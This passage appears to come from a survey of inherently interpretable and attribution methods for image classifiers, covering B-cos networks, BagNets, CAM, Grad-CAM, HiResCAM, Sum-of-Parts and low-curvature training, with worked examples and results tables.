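Their next design keeps the direction of each unit's weights fixed after training and lets only the size vary with the image. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replace the weighted sum $w^\top x$ with

$$\text{B-cos}(x; w) = \hat{w}^\top x \cdot |\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B-1},$$

where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ divided by its length, and $B$ is a number that the designer chooses, usually 2. With $B = 1$ the unit is linear. With a larger $B$ it is already nonlinear, so the network needs no ReLUs.

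Since $\hat{w}$ has length 1, the size of the output is $\lVert x \rVert\,|\cos(x, \hat{w})|^{B}$. Longer weights can increase an ordinary unit's output, but this unit's output for a given input increases only if its weights turn towards that input. A larger $B$ makes the unit more selective. Its weights must be within 60° of the input to produce at least half of the maximum output when $B = 1$, and within 45° when $B = 2$.

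The training loss treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and rewards a large score for the correct class. The score can get large only if units in every layer produce large outputs, so training pushes their weights towards patterns that are typical of the class. Training a linear classifier doesn't have this effect, because its best weights depend as much on the class it must reject as on the class it must recognise. In a small two-class example, Böhle and colleagues found that with a large $B$ the best weights for a class pointed in the same direction whatever the other class was.

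Greater selectivity lowers accuracy. As $B$ rose from 1.25 to 2 to 2.5, the accuracy of a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.8% to 93.2% to 92.4%, while its explanations located objects better. The extra calculations also increased training and running time by up to 60%.

### From many layers to one matrix

A layer of B-cos units multiplies its input $a$ by a matrix. Each row is one unit's $\hat{w}$, multiplied by that unit's value of $|\cos(a, \hat{w})|^{B-1}$. If $\tilde{W}_l$ is the matrix of layer $l$ for the current image, the scores of a network with $L$ layers are

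$$f(x) = \tilde{W}_L\,\tilde{W}_{L-1}\cdots\tilde{W}_1\,x = W(x)\,x.$$

Stopping the product at an earlier layer gives the same kind of explanation for a unit in that layer. Software can compute one row of $W(x)$ with a backward pass from the class score that treats all the cosines as constants.

The networks have no bias terms, because the equation would not hold with them. The only constant is a fixed number added to every class score during training, so that a score of zero corresponds to a probability of 1/C, where C is the number of classes. The contributions do not include this constant.

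The networks also take six values per pixel, $(r, g, b, 1-r, 1-g, 1-b)$. These always add up to 3, so a black pixel can receive credit, which it could not if all its values were zero. The ratio between the weights for $r$ and $1-r$ determines a shade of red, and likewise for the other colours, so software can display $W(x)$ as a colour picture. The pictures often look very much like the object, but they show only pixels with a positive contribution, so a viewer cannot see the evidence against the class.

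### Accuracy and localisation on ImageNet

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, converted many standard designs and trained them on ImageNet. They tested the explanations with the grid pointing game, on 500 three-by-three grids of photographs that the network classified correctly and confidently. The score is the share of positive contributions in the right cell, averaged over the nine classes, so a uniform map gets 11%. They blurred the maps slightly before scoring them. All numbers in the table are percentages, and the last three columns are localisation scores.

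| Network | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, B-cos | $W(x)$ contributions | Integrated gradients, same B-cos network | Integrated gradients, standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4 | 69.0 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.6 | 75.6 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 27.1 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |

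The first four B-cos networks lose at most two percentage points of accuracy. Much of that loss comes from removing the biases, which also lowers the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50. ConvNeXt-Tiny loses five points, which Böhle and colleagues attribute to a training procedure tuned for the standard version.

A high localisation score does not show that each contribution has the right size. The test penalises small contributions in other cells, but Böhle and colleagues acknowledge that these may be faithful to the model.

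Some networks also learned an unintended strategy. They gave every class a large positive score based on the image border, then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. $W(x)$ represented this computation correctly, so its maps highlighted the border. Böhle and colleagues fixed this by changing the training target for each wrong class from 0 to 1 divided by the number of classes, which removed the reward for strongly negative scores.

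### Converting trained networks

Training from scratch takes a lot of computation, so *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) converts existing networks. The first step leaves the predictions unchanged. Standard networks subtract an average from each colour value $r$ and divide by a standard deviation to get $r'$. Doing the same to $1 - r$ gives $-r'$. If the first layer's weight for that colour is $v$, weighting $r'$ by $v/2$ and $-r'$ by $-v/2$ gives $v r'$, as before. The second step sets $B$ to 2, deletes all the biases, and trains the network further to recover its accuracy. The converted networks keep their ReLUs.

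The table gives ImageNet accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how much faster the converted network reached the accuracy of the B-cos network trained from scratch.

| Network | Before conversion | B-cos from scratch | Converted | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8 | 68.7 | 71.5 | 3.1 times |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 76.3 | 5.0 times |
| ResNet-50, older weights | 76.1 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 2.0 times |
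| ResNet-50, newer weights | 80.9 | 75.9 | 77.3 | 9.0 times |

The gains over the original networks may come from the additional training, which lasted up to 90 passes through the data. The network that started from the stronger ResNet-50 lost 3.6 points. Removing the biases greatly improved the explanations. A ResNet-18 trained further without biases had a localisation score of 87.6%, compared with 47.2% for one that kept them, and the two were about equally accurate.

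Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. When they explained the similarity between an image and a phrase such as "A photo of a cow", the contributions were spread widely over the image. They got much sharper maps by giving more weight to the image positions that matched the text best. But those maps explain the reweighted similarity, not the one the model outputs.

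Later work has used the units beyond image classifiers. *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies them to networks that generate images, and *B-cos GNNs* (2026) to networks for graphs. *FaCT* (2025) explains a decision in terms of concepts by combining the units with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's values as a combination of a few learned features.

Results on X-rays have been more mixed than those on photograph grids. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) compares attribution maps with regions marked on the images. In one comparison, the average overlap was 15.6% for Grad-CAM on a standard network, 1.6% for the contributions of a B-cos network, and 4.6% for the better of two modified B-cos networks. On a second measure, based on where the positive values fall, the same modified network scored 16.2%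 and Grad-CAM 14.1%.

### Why W(x) is not the gradient

In a ReLU network, $W$ stays constant within a linear region, so it is the gradient. In a B-cos network, $W$ changes continuously with the image. The product rule gives

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = W_i(x) + \sum_j x_j \frac{\partial W_j}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

The explanation contains only the first term. The second term is how a pixel affects the score by changing the weights. The penalty of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola makes this term small, but B-cos training has no such penalty.

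Take a single unit with $B = 2$ and weight (1, 0), at the input (3, 4). The input has length 5, so the cosine is 0.6. The unit's output is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8, and $W(x) = (0.6, 0)$. Written as a formula, the output is

$$f = \frac{x_1^2}{\sqrt{x_1^2 + x_2^2}}$$

for positive inputs, which depends on the second input although its weight is zero. Brightening that input turns the whole input away from the weights and lowers the cosine.

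| | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W(x)$ | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Gradient | 0.984 | −0.288 | |
| $W(x)$ times input | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Gradient times input | 2.952 | −1.152 | 1.8 |
| Shapley values, zero baseline | 2.4 | −0.6 | 1.8 |
| Fall in score if this input alone becomes zero | 1.8 | −1.2 | |

Both sets of contributions add up to 1.8. The gradient's contributions do so because the unit is homogeneous. If the second input rises from 4 to 4.1, the output falls by 0.028. The gradient predicts a fall of 0.029, while $W(x)$ predicts no change.

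Neither $W(x)$ nor the gradient version correctly predicts the effect of removing an input in both cases. Setting the second input to zero raises the score by 1.2, from 1.8 to 3. The gradient version comes close, at 1.152, while $W(x)$ misses the rise completely. Setting the first input to zero lowers the score by 1.8, which $W(x)$ predicts exactly and the gradient version overstates by more than half.

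For any single unit with a positive output, the gradient differs from $W(x)$ by

$$\nabla f(x) - W(x) = (B-1)\,c^{B-1}\left(\hat{w} - c\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert}\right),$$

where $c$ is the cosine. The bracket is at right angles to the input, which is why the difference never shows up in the sum. Compared with the length of $W(x)$, the difference is $B - 1$ times the sine of the angle between weights and input. For $B = 2$, this is 80% in the example and 17% at an angle of 10°. Better alignment therefore brings the two explanations together.

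In trained networks, $W(x)$ and the gradient still seem to differ greatly. A B-cos network whose normalisation layers divide by stored values is homogeneous, so its integrated gradients from zero equal gradient times input. For such a network, the ResNet-50 scores of 90.2% and 57.5% in the localisation table measure how differently $W(x)$ and the gradient distribute the same total.

Some B-cos networks instead divide by a standard deviation computed from the current image, and then even the sums differ. For example, the function $x_1 / \lVert x \rVert$ equals 0.6 at (3, 4). Treating $1/\lVert x \rVert$ as a weight gives the contributions (0.6, 0), which sum to 0.6. Gradient times input gives (0.384, −0.384), which sums to zero because scaling the whole input by a positive factor leaves the value unchanged.

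### Every function has such a form

The equation $f(x) = W(x)\,x$ places no restriction on a network. For any function $f$ and any input other than zero, one can choose

$$W(x) = \frac{f(x)\,x^\top}{\lVert x \rVert^2},$$

and $W(x)\,x = f(x)$ follows because $x^\top x = \lVert x \rVert^2$. This $W(x)$ is a copy of the image, multiplied by one number. It gives bright pixels more credit than dark ones whatever the network does with them. For the B-cos unit at (3, 4) it is (0.216, 0.288), with the contributions (0.648, 1.152), so most of the credit goes to the input whose weight is zero.

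Countless other choices work too, since one can add any list of numbers at right angles to the image without changing the sum. In the example, these are all the lists

$$(0.6,\ 0) + t\,(4,\ -3).$$

The B-cos explanation has $t = 0$, the gradient has $t = 0.096$, and the copy of the image has $t = -0.096$. For a single unit with $B = 2$, $W(x)$ is always halfway between the gradient and the copy of the image. So being exact in sum is not evidence that a particular $W(x)$ describes the network well.

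Böhle, Singh and colleagues answer that their matrix is the one the network effectively applies to the image to compute its outputs. *B-cos GNNs* adds that the decomposition has "genuine interpretive content beyond formal exactness" because a unit responds strongly only when its weights align with its input.

The first answer excludes the copy of the image, which no layer computes, but it does not single out one matrix. The network uses the image twice, in the weighted sum and in the cosine, and the definition of $W(x)$ treats only the first use as input. Which factor is the weight and which is the input is a convention, as with $x_1x_2$, where either factor can be the weight of the other. Arya and colleagues have to make the same choice for GELU, a smooth alternative to the ReLU, which they split into its input and a factor that they call a weight. Any activation function that is zero at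 zero can be split this way. An ordinary network without biases therefore also applies a matrix to the image, but Böhle and colleagues designed B-cos networks because such matrices are hard to interpret.

The case therefore rests mainly on training, for which the evidence is better. The copy of the image has the same pattern for every class, so in a grid of nine photographs its shares average 11%, far below the 85% to 92% of most B-cos networks. Arya and colleagues found that converted networks had poor explanations before the additional training and good ones after a single pass through the data. Why training has this effect is less certain. The argument from the unit's maximum output requires weights of length 1, but a batch normalisation layer cancels the effect of the length of the weights in the layer before it. Arya and colleagues stopped normalising the weights and got equally good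 localisation, so the selectivity from $B$ may matter more than the maximum.

This evidence supports reading $W(x)$ as a picture of the patterns in the image that match the network's weights, but not using it to predict what happens when a pixel changes, since a pixel with no contribution can still lower the score by reducing a cosine. Anyone with access to the network can check how much this matters for a given image by computing the full gradient, which takes only one more backward pass.

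## Networks that add up evidence over image regions

Neither bias-free networks nor B-cos networks limit which pixels can interact. A designer can set such a limit by processing each region of the image with many nonlinear layers and combining the results only by addition. Pixels can then interact only if they share a region, and the class score is exactly a sum of one term per region. For example, a sum of scores for pairs of neighbouring pixels could separate the two classes of ring images, which no additive model over single pixels can do.

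### A score for every small patch

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built convolutional networks of this kind, which they call BagNets. For each patch $x_p$ of $q$ by $q$ pixels, a series of layers computes 2,048 features $\phi(x_p)$. A linear classifier with weights $w_c$ turns them into a score for class $c$, and the network averages these scores over all $N$ patches:

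$$S_c(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N} w_c^\top \phi(x_p).$$

Each patch contributes its own score divided by $N$. The forward pass computes these numbers anyway, so the explanation needs no gradient.

The design is a ResNet-50 in which one-by-one filters replace most of the three-by-three ones. A one-by-one filter combines values at a single position, so it does not widen the area of the image that a unit depends on. The table gives results for three patch sizes on 224-by-224-pixel images. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports the accuracies, which are for the network's first guess on ImageNet.

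| Patch | Share of the image in one patch | Accuracy | Correlation with VGG-16's class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | 0.2% | 41.4% | 0.70 |
| 17 × 17 | 0.6% | 55.1% | 0.79 |
| 33 × 33 | 2.2% | 61.3% | 0.88 |

An ordinary ResNet-50 reaches about 76%, some 15 percentage points more than the BagNet with the largest patches. The gap is smaller if the correct class only has to be among the top five guesses. BagNets with 17-pixel patches then reach 80.5%, about as good as AlexNet, and those with 33-pixel patches reach 87.6%. BagNets are also slower, at 155 images per second against 570 for ResNet-50, because they shrink the image less through their layers.

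Patch scores can reveal when a network relies on unexpected features. Fingers in front of a greenish background count strongly in favour of the tench, a large fish, because people in the training photographs hold it up. BagNet-33 misclassified a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple, and the patches that contributed most showed the green edges of sliced cucumber. The exact sizes of the scores matter little. When Brendel and Bethge replaced every patch score with 1 or 0, depending on whether it exceeded a threshold, top-5 accuracy stayed within 3 to 4 percentage points of the original for some thresholds.

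### Did standard networks also add up local evidence?

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether the standard networks of the time worked much like BagNets. Masking several parts of an image at once lowers a BagNet's score by the sum of the drops from masking each part alone, if the parts are more than $q$ pixels apart. To see whether this held for other networks, they divided the image into squares and replaced every second square in every second row with its average colour. For VGG-16, the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects were closely correlated once the squares were larger than about 30 pixels. Deeper networks showed more interaction between the masked squares.

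Correlation is a lenient test of additivity. If masking everything at once always had half the summed effect of the separate maskings, the correlation would still be perfect, although the network would be far from additive.

A second experiment used images scrambled by an algorithm that keeps the statistics of local features but destroys the overall shape. VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%, while people found the scrambled images much harder to recognise. But the algorithm works by matching statistics of a network's hidden layers, which favours networks of the same type, and it does not work for ResNets and DenseNets.

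They also masked the 100 squares of 8 by 8 pixels that a map ranked highest, about an eighth of the image, and recorded the average probability of the class that had been most probable before masking. A lower probability indicates a better map.

| Network tested | Gradient map | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | BagNet-17's patch scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.369 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.151 |
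| ResNet-50 | 0.528 | 0.492 | 0.379 | 0.263 |
| DenseNet-169 | 0.589 | 0.515 | 0.423 | 0.326 |

Brendel and Bethge take this as evidence that the networks rely on the same parts of the image. The result is also a reason to be cautious about deletion tests, because the BagNet's scores beat every map computed from the tested network, even though randomising that network's weights would leave the scores unchanged.

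*CNNs Avoid Curse of Dimensionality by Learning on Patches* (2022) argues that networks trained in the standard way implicitly learn to label patches, and supports this with heat maps of the networks' predictions on single patches. But a network that can label isolated patches does not necessarily add up those labels when it processes a whole image.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, cut images into grids and shuffled the tiles. With nine large tiles, a ResNet-50 with standard training kept 83% of its original accuracy, which fits the idea that the overall arrangement matters little. With 36 tiles it kept only 28%, while a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62% and the 20 people who did the same task kept 76%.

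Burgert and colleagues conclude that the older networks rely on local shape rather than texture, and that better training reduces this reliance. Their result does not rule out that the networks sum evidence over patches, because shuffling the tiles would also damage nearly all of a BagNet's evidence. Each of the 36 tiles is about 37 pixels wide, so only about 2% of patches 33 pixels wide would fit inside a single tile. The result also suggests that findings about the networks of 2019 may not hold for the same architecture with newer training.

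The visual anagrams are the clearest evidence against local sums. Each is a pair of images in which the same puzzle pieces, moved and rotated, form two different objects. The three BagNets scored between 1.4% and 5.5% on recognising both images of a pair. The models with high scores depended on interactions between distant parts of the image, so a sum over small patches cannot describe them.

### Class activation mapping

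Many standard networks already end in a sum over positions. Their last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, small grids with one value per position, and the network averages each map before a single linear layer computes the class scores. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used this to explain the scores. Let $A^k_{ij}$ be the value of map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ the number of positions, and $w_k^c$ the weight of map $k$ for class $c$. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

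$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \sum_{i,j} \left(\frac{1}{Z}\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\right).$$

The term in brackets is the contribution of one position. The contributions add up exactly to the class score because Zhou and colleagues set the last layer's bias to zero; a nonzero bias would remain as a constant. The class activation map, or CAM, is the map of these contributions enlarged to the size of the image.

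ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet have this ending by design, so the split needs no changes to them and doesn't lower their accuracy. Other networks need new final layers and further training, which lowered VGG's top-1 accuracy from 68.8% to 66.6% and AlexNet's from 57.4% to 48.9%, or to 55.1% with two additional convolutional layers. GoogLeNet's accuracy also fell, from 68.1% to 65.0%, but this was because Zhou and colleagues removed some of its layers to get a finer grid of 14 by 14 positions.

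### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Grad-CAM was designed to give such maps for any convolutional network, without changing it. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replace the weight of each feature map with the average derivative of the class score over that map's positions:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij}\Bigr).$$

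In a network that averages its maps before the linear layer, the derivative is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position. Grad-CAM's averaging therefore leaves the derivative unchanged, and before the ReLU its map gives the exact split of the score across positions. The ReLU then removes the evidence against the class. If two positions contribute 5 and −3 to a score of 2, the map shows 5 and 0.

If the final layer has a separate weight for each position, the derivatives differ and averaging them mixes up the positions. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, correct this by multiplying each value by its own derivative:

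$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

Take one feature map with two positions, values 2 and 4, and final weights 3 and 0. The score is 6.

| | First position | Second position | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature value | 2 | 4 | |
| Final weight | 3 | 0 | |
| HiResCAM | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Grad-CAM | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Grad-CAM gives both positions the average weight of 1.5, so it attributes twice as much to the position that contributes nothing to the score as to the one that produces all of it.

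HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. If a single linear layer follows those maps, the class score is a linear function of them. The HiResCAM values then add up to the class score minus the bias, and the value at each position equals the drop in the score when that position's features are set to zero. Draelos and Carin prove this for any convolutional network that ends in one fully connected layer.

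Neither method has the guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as the original VGG. If those layers use ReLUs and have no biases, HiResCAM's values still add up to the score, for the same reason as in bias-free networks. But interactions between positions can make a position's value differ from the change in score when that position is removed.

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 object classes. They used versions of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the averaging step, because that step would make the two maps the same. Grad-CAM's average distance from the locations the network used was between 0.63 and 3.03, depending on the class and the network, and HiResCAM's was always 0. The zeros are not an independent finding, because the proof equates the locations the network used with HiResCAM's own values.

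Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps, with five answers to each question. They more often judged Grad-CAM's highlighted area to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, and more focused on the object for 18. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' outlines, at 31.8% against 29.1% for the ResNet. Draelos and Carin therefore warn against judging explanations by their overlap with the object, since a network may recognise trains by their tracks. They also found chest scans in which Grad-CAM pointed to the heart and the body wall for a lung finding, while HiResCAM pointed to the lungs.

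### How much of the image affects one position

The guarantee concerns positions in the last feature maps, and each of these depends on many pixels. The area of the image that can affect a position is its receptive field. Its width follows from the filter widths $k_l$ and the step sizes $s_l$ with which the layers move across the image, counting pooling layers too:

$$r = 1 + \sum_l (k_l - 1)\prod_{m<l} s_m.$$

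In the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the receptive field is 196 pixels wide, in an image 224 pixels wide. In a ResNet-50 it is more than 400 pixels wide, so a position near the middle can depend on every pixel of the image. Brendel and Bethge point out that this makes it unclear how a class activation map relates to the pixels. BagNets avoid this problem by keeping the receptive field at 9, 17 or 33 pixels.

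Enlarging the map to the size of the image assumes that each position mainly describes the pixels beneath it. Training often makes this roughly true, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. For example, the filter (0, 0, 1) copies each pixel's right-hand neighbour, so after ten layers of such filters, every position holds the value of the pixel ten places to its right. The split over positions is still exact, but the enlarged map highlights pixels ten places to the left of the ones that matter.

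### Highlighting parts the network cannot use

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, tested the maps on a network that could not use the bottom of the image. They removed the last pooling layer from a VGG-16, which left feature maps of 14 by 14 positions. In the first fully connected layer, they fixed all the weights from the lower nine rows at zero, and they trained the network on ImageNet. The top five rows depend only on the first 170 rows of pixels, so the last 54 rows, 24% of the image, are a "dead zone" with no effect on any score. The dead zone reduced first-guess accuracy from 71.5% to 66.5%.

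They then made 100 images by joining the top of one animal photograph to the bottom of another of the same kind of animal, and another 100 with an image generator. To measure how much of a map lay in the dead zone, they divided the Euclidean norm of that part by the norm of the whole map. For a uniform map, this share would be 49%. On the joined photographs, the share was 22.7% for Grad-CAM and between 19.9% and 51.7% for six related methods. Results on the generated images were similar.

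This can provably happen even before training. If a network has one convolutional layer with more than 20 random filters, followed by a random linear layer whose weights for the lower half are zero, Grad-CAM's expected value is positive at every position whose patch isn't completely black. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a single weight, averaged over the whole grid, so features in the lower half get the same weights as those in the upper half. The weighted sum is as likely to be negative as positive, but the ReLU sets negative sums to zero, which makes the expected value positive.

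HiResCAM's map was exactly zero in the dead zone, because the derivatives there are zero. But it was zero in every row of pixels from the 89th down, which is 61% of the image. The first 82 of those rows are above the dead zone and can change the score, because they lie in the receptive fields of the upper feature positions. So pixels that the map doesn't highlight can still affect the score, even when the map describes the feature positions correctly. A gradient map of the same network would also be zero throughout the dead zone, but it could be nonzero in those 82 rows.

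### Patches that share pixels

Small receptive fields make the location of the evidence much more certain, but they do not make patch scores exact for removing pixels. In a row of three white pixels, let each pair of neighbours score 1 if both are white and 0 otherwise, and let the class score be the sum:

$$f = x_1x_2 + x_2x_3.$$

Each patch contributes 1 to the score of 2. Blacking out the first patch lowers the score by 2, not 1, because the middle pixel belongs to both patches. The contribution of 1 is the effect of leaving the patch's term out of the sum, which no one can do by changing the image.

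The patch scores also don't determine how to divide a patch's credit among its pixels. In a BagNet with patches of 33 × 33 pixels, about 91 million of the 1.26 billion pairs of pixels in an image share a patch and can interact. A gradient map of such a network still has all the weaknesses described earlier, but only among pixels close enough to share a patch.

Recent medical classifiers have used both kinds of sum. *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) classifies chest X-rays by processing each patch separately with an ordinary image classifier and averaging the raw class scores. Each patch's score depends only on that patch. The display shows evidence for a finding in red and evidence against it in blue. Such a network cannot use relations between distant parts of the image. For example, doctors usually judge whether a heart is enlarged by comparing its width with the chest's, and a small patch doesn't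 contain both.

*SAP-ViT* (2026) also splits each class score into one term per patch, but uses a vision transformer. Its earlier layers mix information between patches, so each term can depend on the rest of the image, as in a class activation map. The paper therefore calls the mapping from these terms back to the image approximate.

### Groups of pixels that the network learns

Instead of using fixed patches, *Sum-of-Parts* lets the network learn which parts of an image belong together, and gives a mathematical argument for doing so. It measures how well the contributions $\alpha_i$ of groups $G_i$ predict the score when only the pixels in a set $S$ are visible:

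$$\left|\,f(x_S) - f(0) - \sum_{G_i \subseteq S}\alpha_i\,\right|.$$

A group counts only if all its pixels are visible. For the three-pixel score above, the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3} with contributions of 1 each make this error zero for every set $S$. With single pixels, the lowest possible total error over all the sets is 2, which we get by giving the middle pixel 1 and the others 0.

*Sum-of-Parts* proves a lower bound on this total for larger sums of two products, and calculates that it grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Some of that growth is unavoidable because the number of sets also grows exponentially. The paper also proves that $m$ groups are enough to eliminate the error for a polynomial with $m$ terms.

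The bound limits how well the contributions predict the effect of showing or hiding pixels. The paper presents it as a limit on how well models with one term per pixel can perform, but the bound does not limit the classifier's accuracy, because the paper lets each term's weight depend on the whole image. With such weights, a sum over pixels can produce any score, as in the earlier equation $f(x) = W(x)\,x$.

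The method starts from a finished classifier $h$ and leaves its weights unchanged. A learned module chooses up to 20 groups, each containing 20% of the image's patches. The classifier scores the image once for each group, with everything else masked, and a second module gives each group a weight $c_i$, which is zero for many of them:

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, h(g_i \odot x),$$

where the mask $g_i$ is 1 inside the group and 0 outside. Both modules learn from the class labels alone.

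On ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with outlined objects, the error rate rose from 9.7% for the original vision transformer to 26.7%. That was the lowest error among the explainable models compared. BagNet's reported error of 50.1% is hard to reconcile with its published accuracies (equivalent to errors of 59%, 45% and 39%), so the size of the advantage over BagNet is uncertain. Five groups worked about as well as 20, while two groups raised the error by 6 points.

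The shapes of learned groups could reveal the class. If the first module recognised a dog and always selected the same pattern of patches for dogs, the content of the patches would hardly matter. To check for this, the researchers trained a separate network to predict the class from the masks alone. Its accuracy was 0.1%, no better than chance, compared with 13.4% for masks derived from FullGrad's maps.

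The group terms add up exactly to the class score, but the modules compute the groups and their weights from the whole image. Blacking out a single patch can therefore change both the groups and their weights, and the contributions for the original image do not predict those changes.

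## Training networks to be smoother or more robust

Patch-based networks limit which pixels can interact. Another approach changes the training instead of the architecture, so that the gradient of the class score varies less as the image changes. The gradient map still has one number per pixel, but it stays accurate for larger changes to the image.

### How curvature limits the error

Suppose the score $f$ is smooth and the image changes from $x$ to $x + h$. Let $g(t) = f(x + th)$ be the score on the way, with $t$ going from 0 to 1. The gradient map predicts a change of $g'(0)$, and its error is

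$$f(x+h) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)^\top h = \int_0^1 (1-t)\,g''(t)\,dt.$$

Let $K$ be the largest curvature on the line, meaning the largest absolute second derivative of the score in any direction. Then $g''(t)$ is at most $K\lVert h\rVert^2$ in size, and since $1-t$ integrates to ½,

$$\bigl|f(x+h) - f(x) - \nabla f(x)^\top h\bigr| \le \tfrac{1}{2} K \lVert h \rVert^2.$$

The earlier example $x_1^2 + 3x_2$ has a curvature of 2 everywhere. For a change of 0.1, the bound is 0.01, which equals the error found when the first pixel rose from 3 to 3.1. If the curvature were a quarter as large, the change could be twice as large for the same error.

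As with interaction scores based on second derivatives, researchers first have to replace the ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus.

Multiplying every score by 0.1 also divides the curvature by ten, but the map becomes no more accurate in proportion to the scores. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the curvature at an image by the length of the gradient there. If this normalised curvature is $C$, then for short changes the error is at most about $\tfrac{1}{2}C\lVert h\rVert$ times the largest change that the gradient predicts for any $h$ of that length. (Their printed version of the bound leaves out the square on the size of the change.)

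### Adversarial training, gradient penalties and low-curvature networks

Researchers developed adversarial training to counter adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice but the network misclassifies them. For each training image, the procedure computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the total change is longer than a fixed limit $\varepsilon$, the procedure shrinks it to that length. After a few such steps, it adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered image correctly. To first order, the worst change of length $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the length of the gradient, so this training also shortens the gradient.

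A gradient penalty directly discourages large input gradients by adding $\lambda\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2$ to the training objective, where $f$ is now the loss and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. Training then requires differentiating this gradient with respect to the weights, which takes a second round of backpropagation.

Low-curvature networks target the curvature itself. For two functions of one variable, with $f(x) = f_2(f_1(x))$, the chain rule gives

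$$\frac{f''}{f'} = \frac{f_1''}{f_1'} + \frac{f_2''}{f_2'}\,f_1'.$$

The normalised curvature of the whole is therefore small if each function has low curvature and the earlier one is not steep. Srinivas and colleagues prove a similar bound for networks with many layers and build a network around it:

1. They replace each ReLU with a centred softplus, $\log\bigl((1+e^{\beta z})/2\bigr)/\beta$. It approaches a ReLU as $\beta$ grows and the straight line $z/2$ as $\beta$ shrinks, whereas the ordinary softplus goes to infinity.
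2. They divide the weights of each convolutional and fully connected layer by the largest factor by which the layer can lengthen any input.
3. They put a limit $\gamma$ on how much each batch normalisation layer can lengthen its input.
4. They let training adjust every $\beta$ and $\gamma$, with a penalty on large values.

If the penalty reaches zero, the network is linear. In practice, the penalty stays well above zero because training balances low curvature against a good fit to the data.

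The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The attacks change each image by a length of at most 0.1, the same limit as in the adversarial training. CURE is an older method that penalises curvature at the training images.

| Training | Gradient length | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Seconds per pass through the data |
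|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 270.9 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 70.4 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 100 |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 69.5 | 77.3% | 39.7% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 89.5 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 270 |
| Low-curvature and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 25.3 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 116.3 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 500 |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 63.8 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 500 |

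Combining the low-curvature design with a gradient penalty cuts the curvature by a factor of more than ten and lowers accuracy by about 0.1 percentage points. But an ordinary softplus with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, reaches the same curvature as the low-curvature design alone and takes no extra time. The gradient penalty also lowers the curvature, although it doesn't target it. Srinivas and colleagues suggest that this is because one part of the loss's second derivative is computed from the gradients of the class scores, so it shrinks when they do.

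These figures concern the loss, which depends only on the probabilities, so they avoid the ambiguity of class-score gradients. With random noise of length 0.001 to 0.1, the low-curvature networks' gradients changed about a tenth as much as the standard network's.

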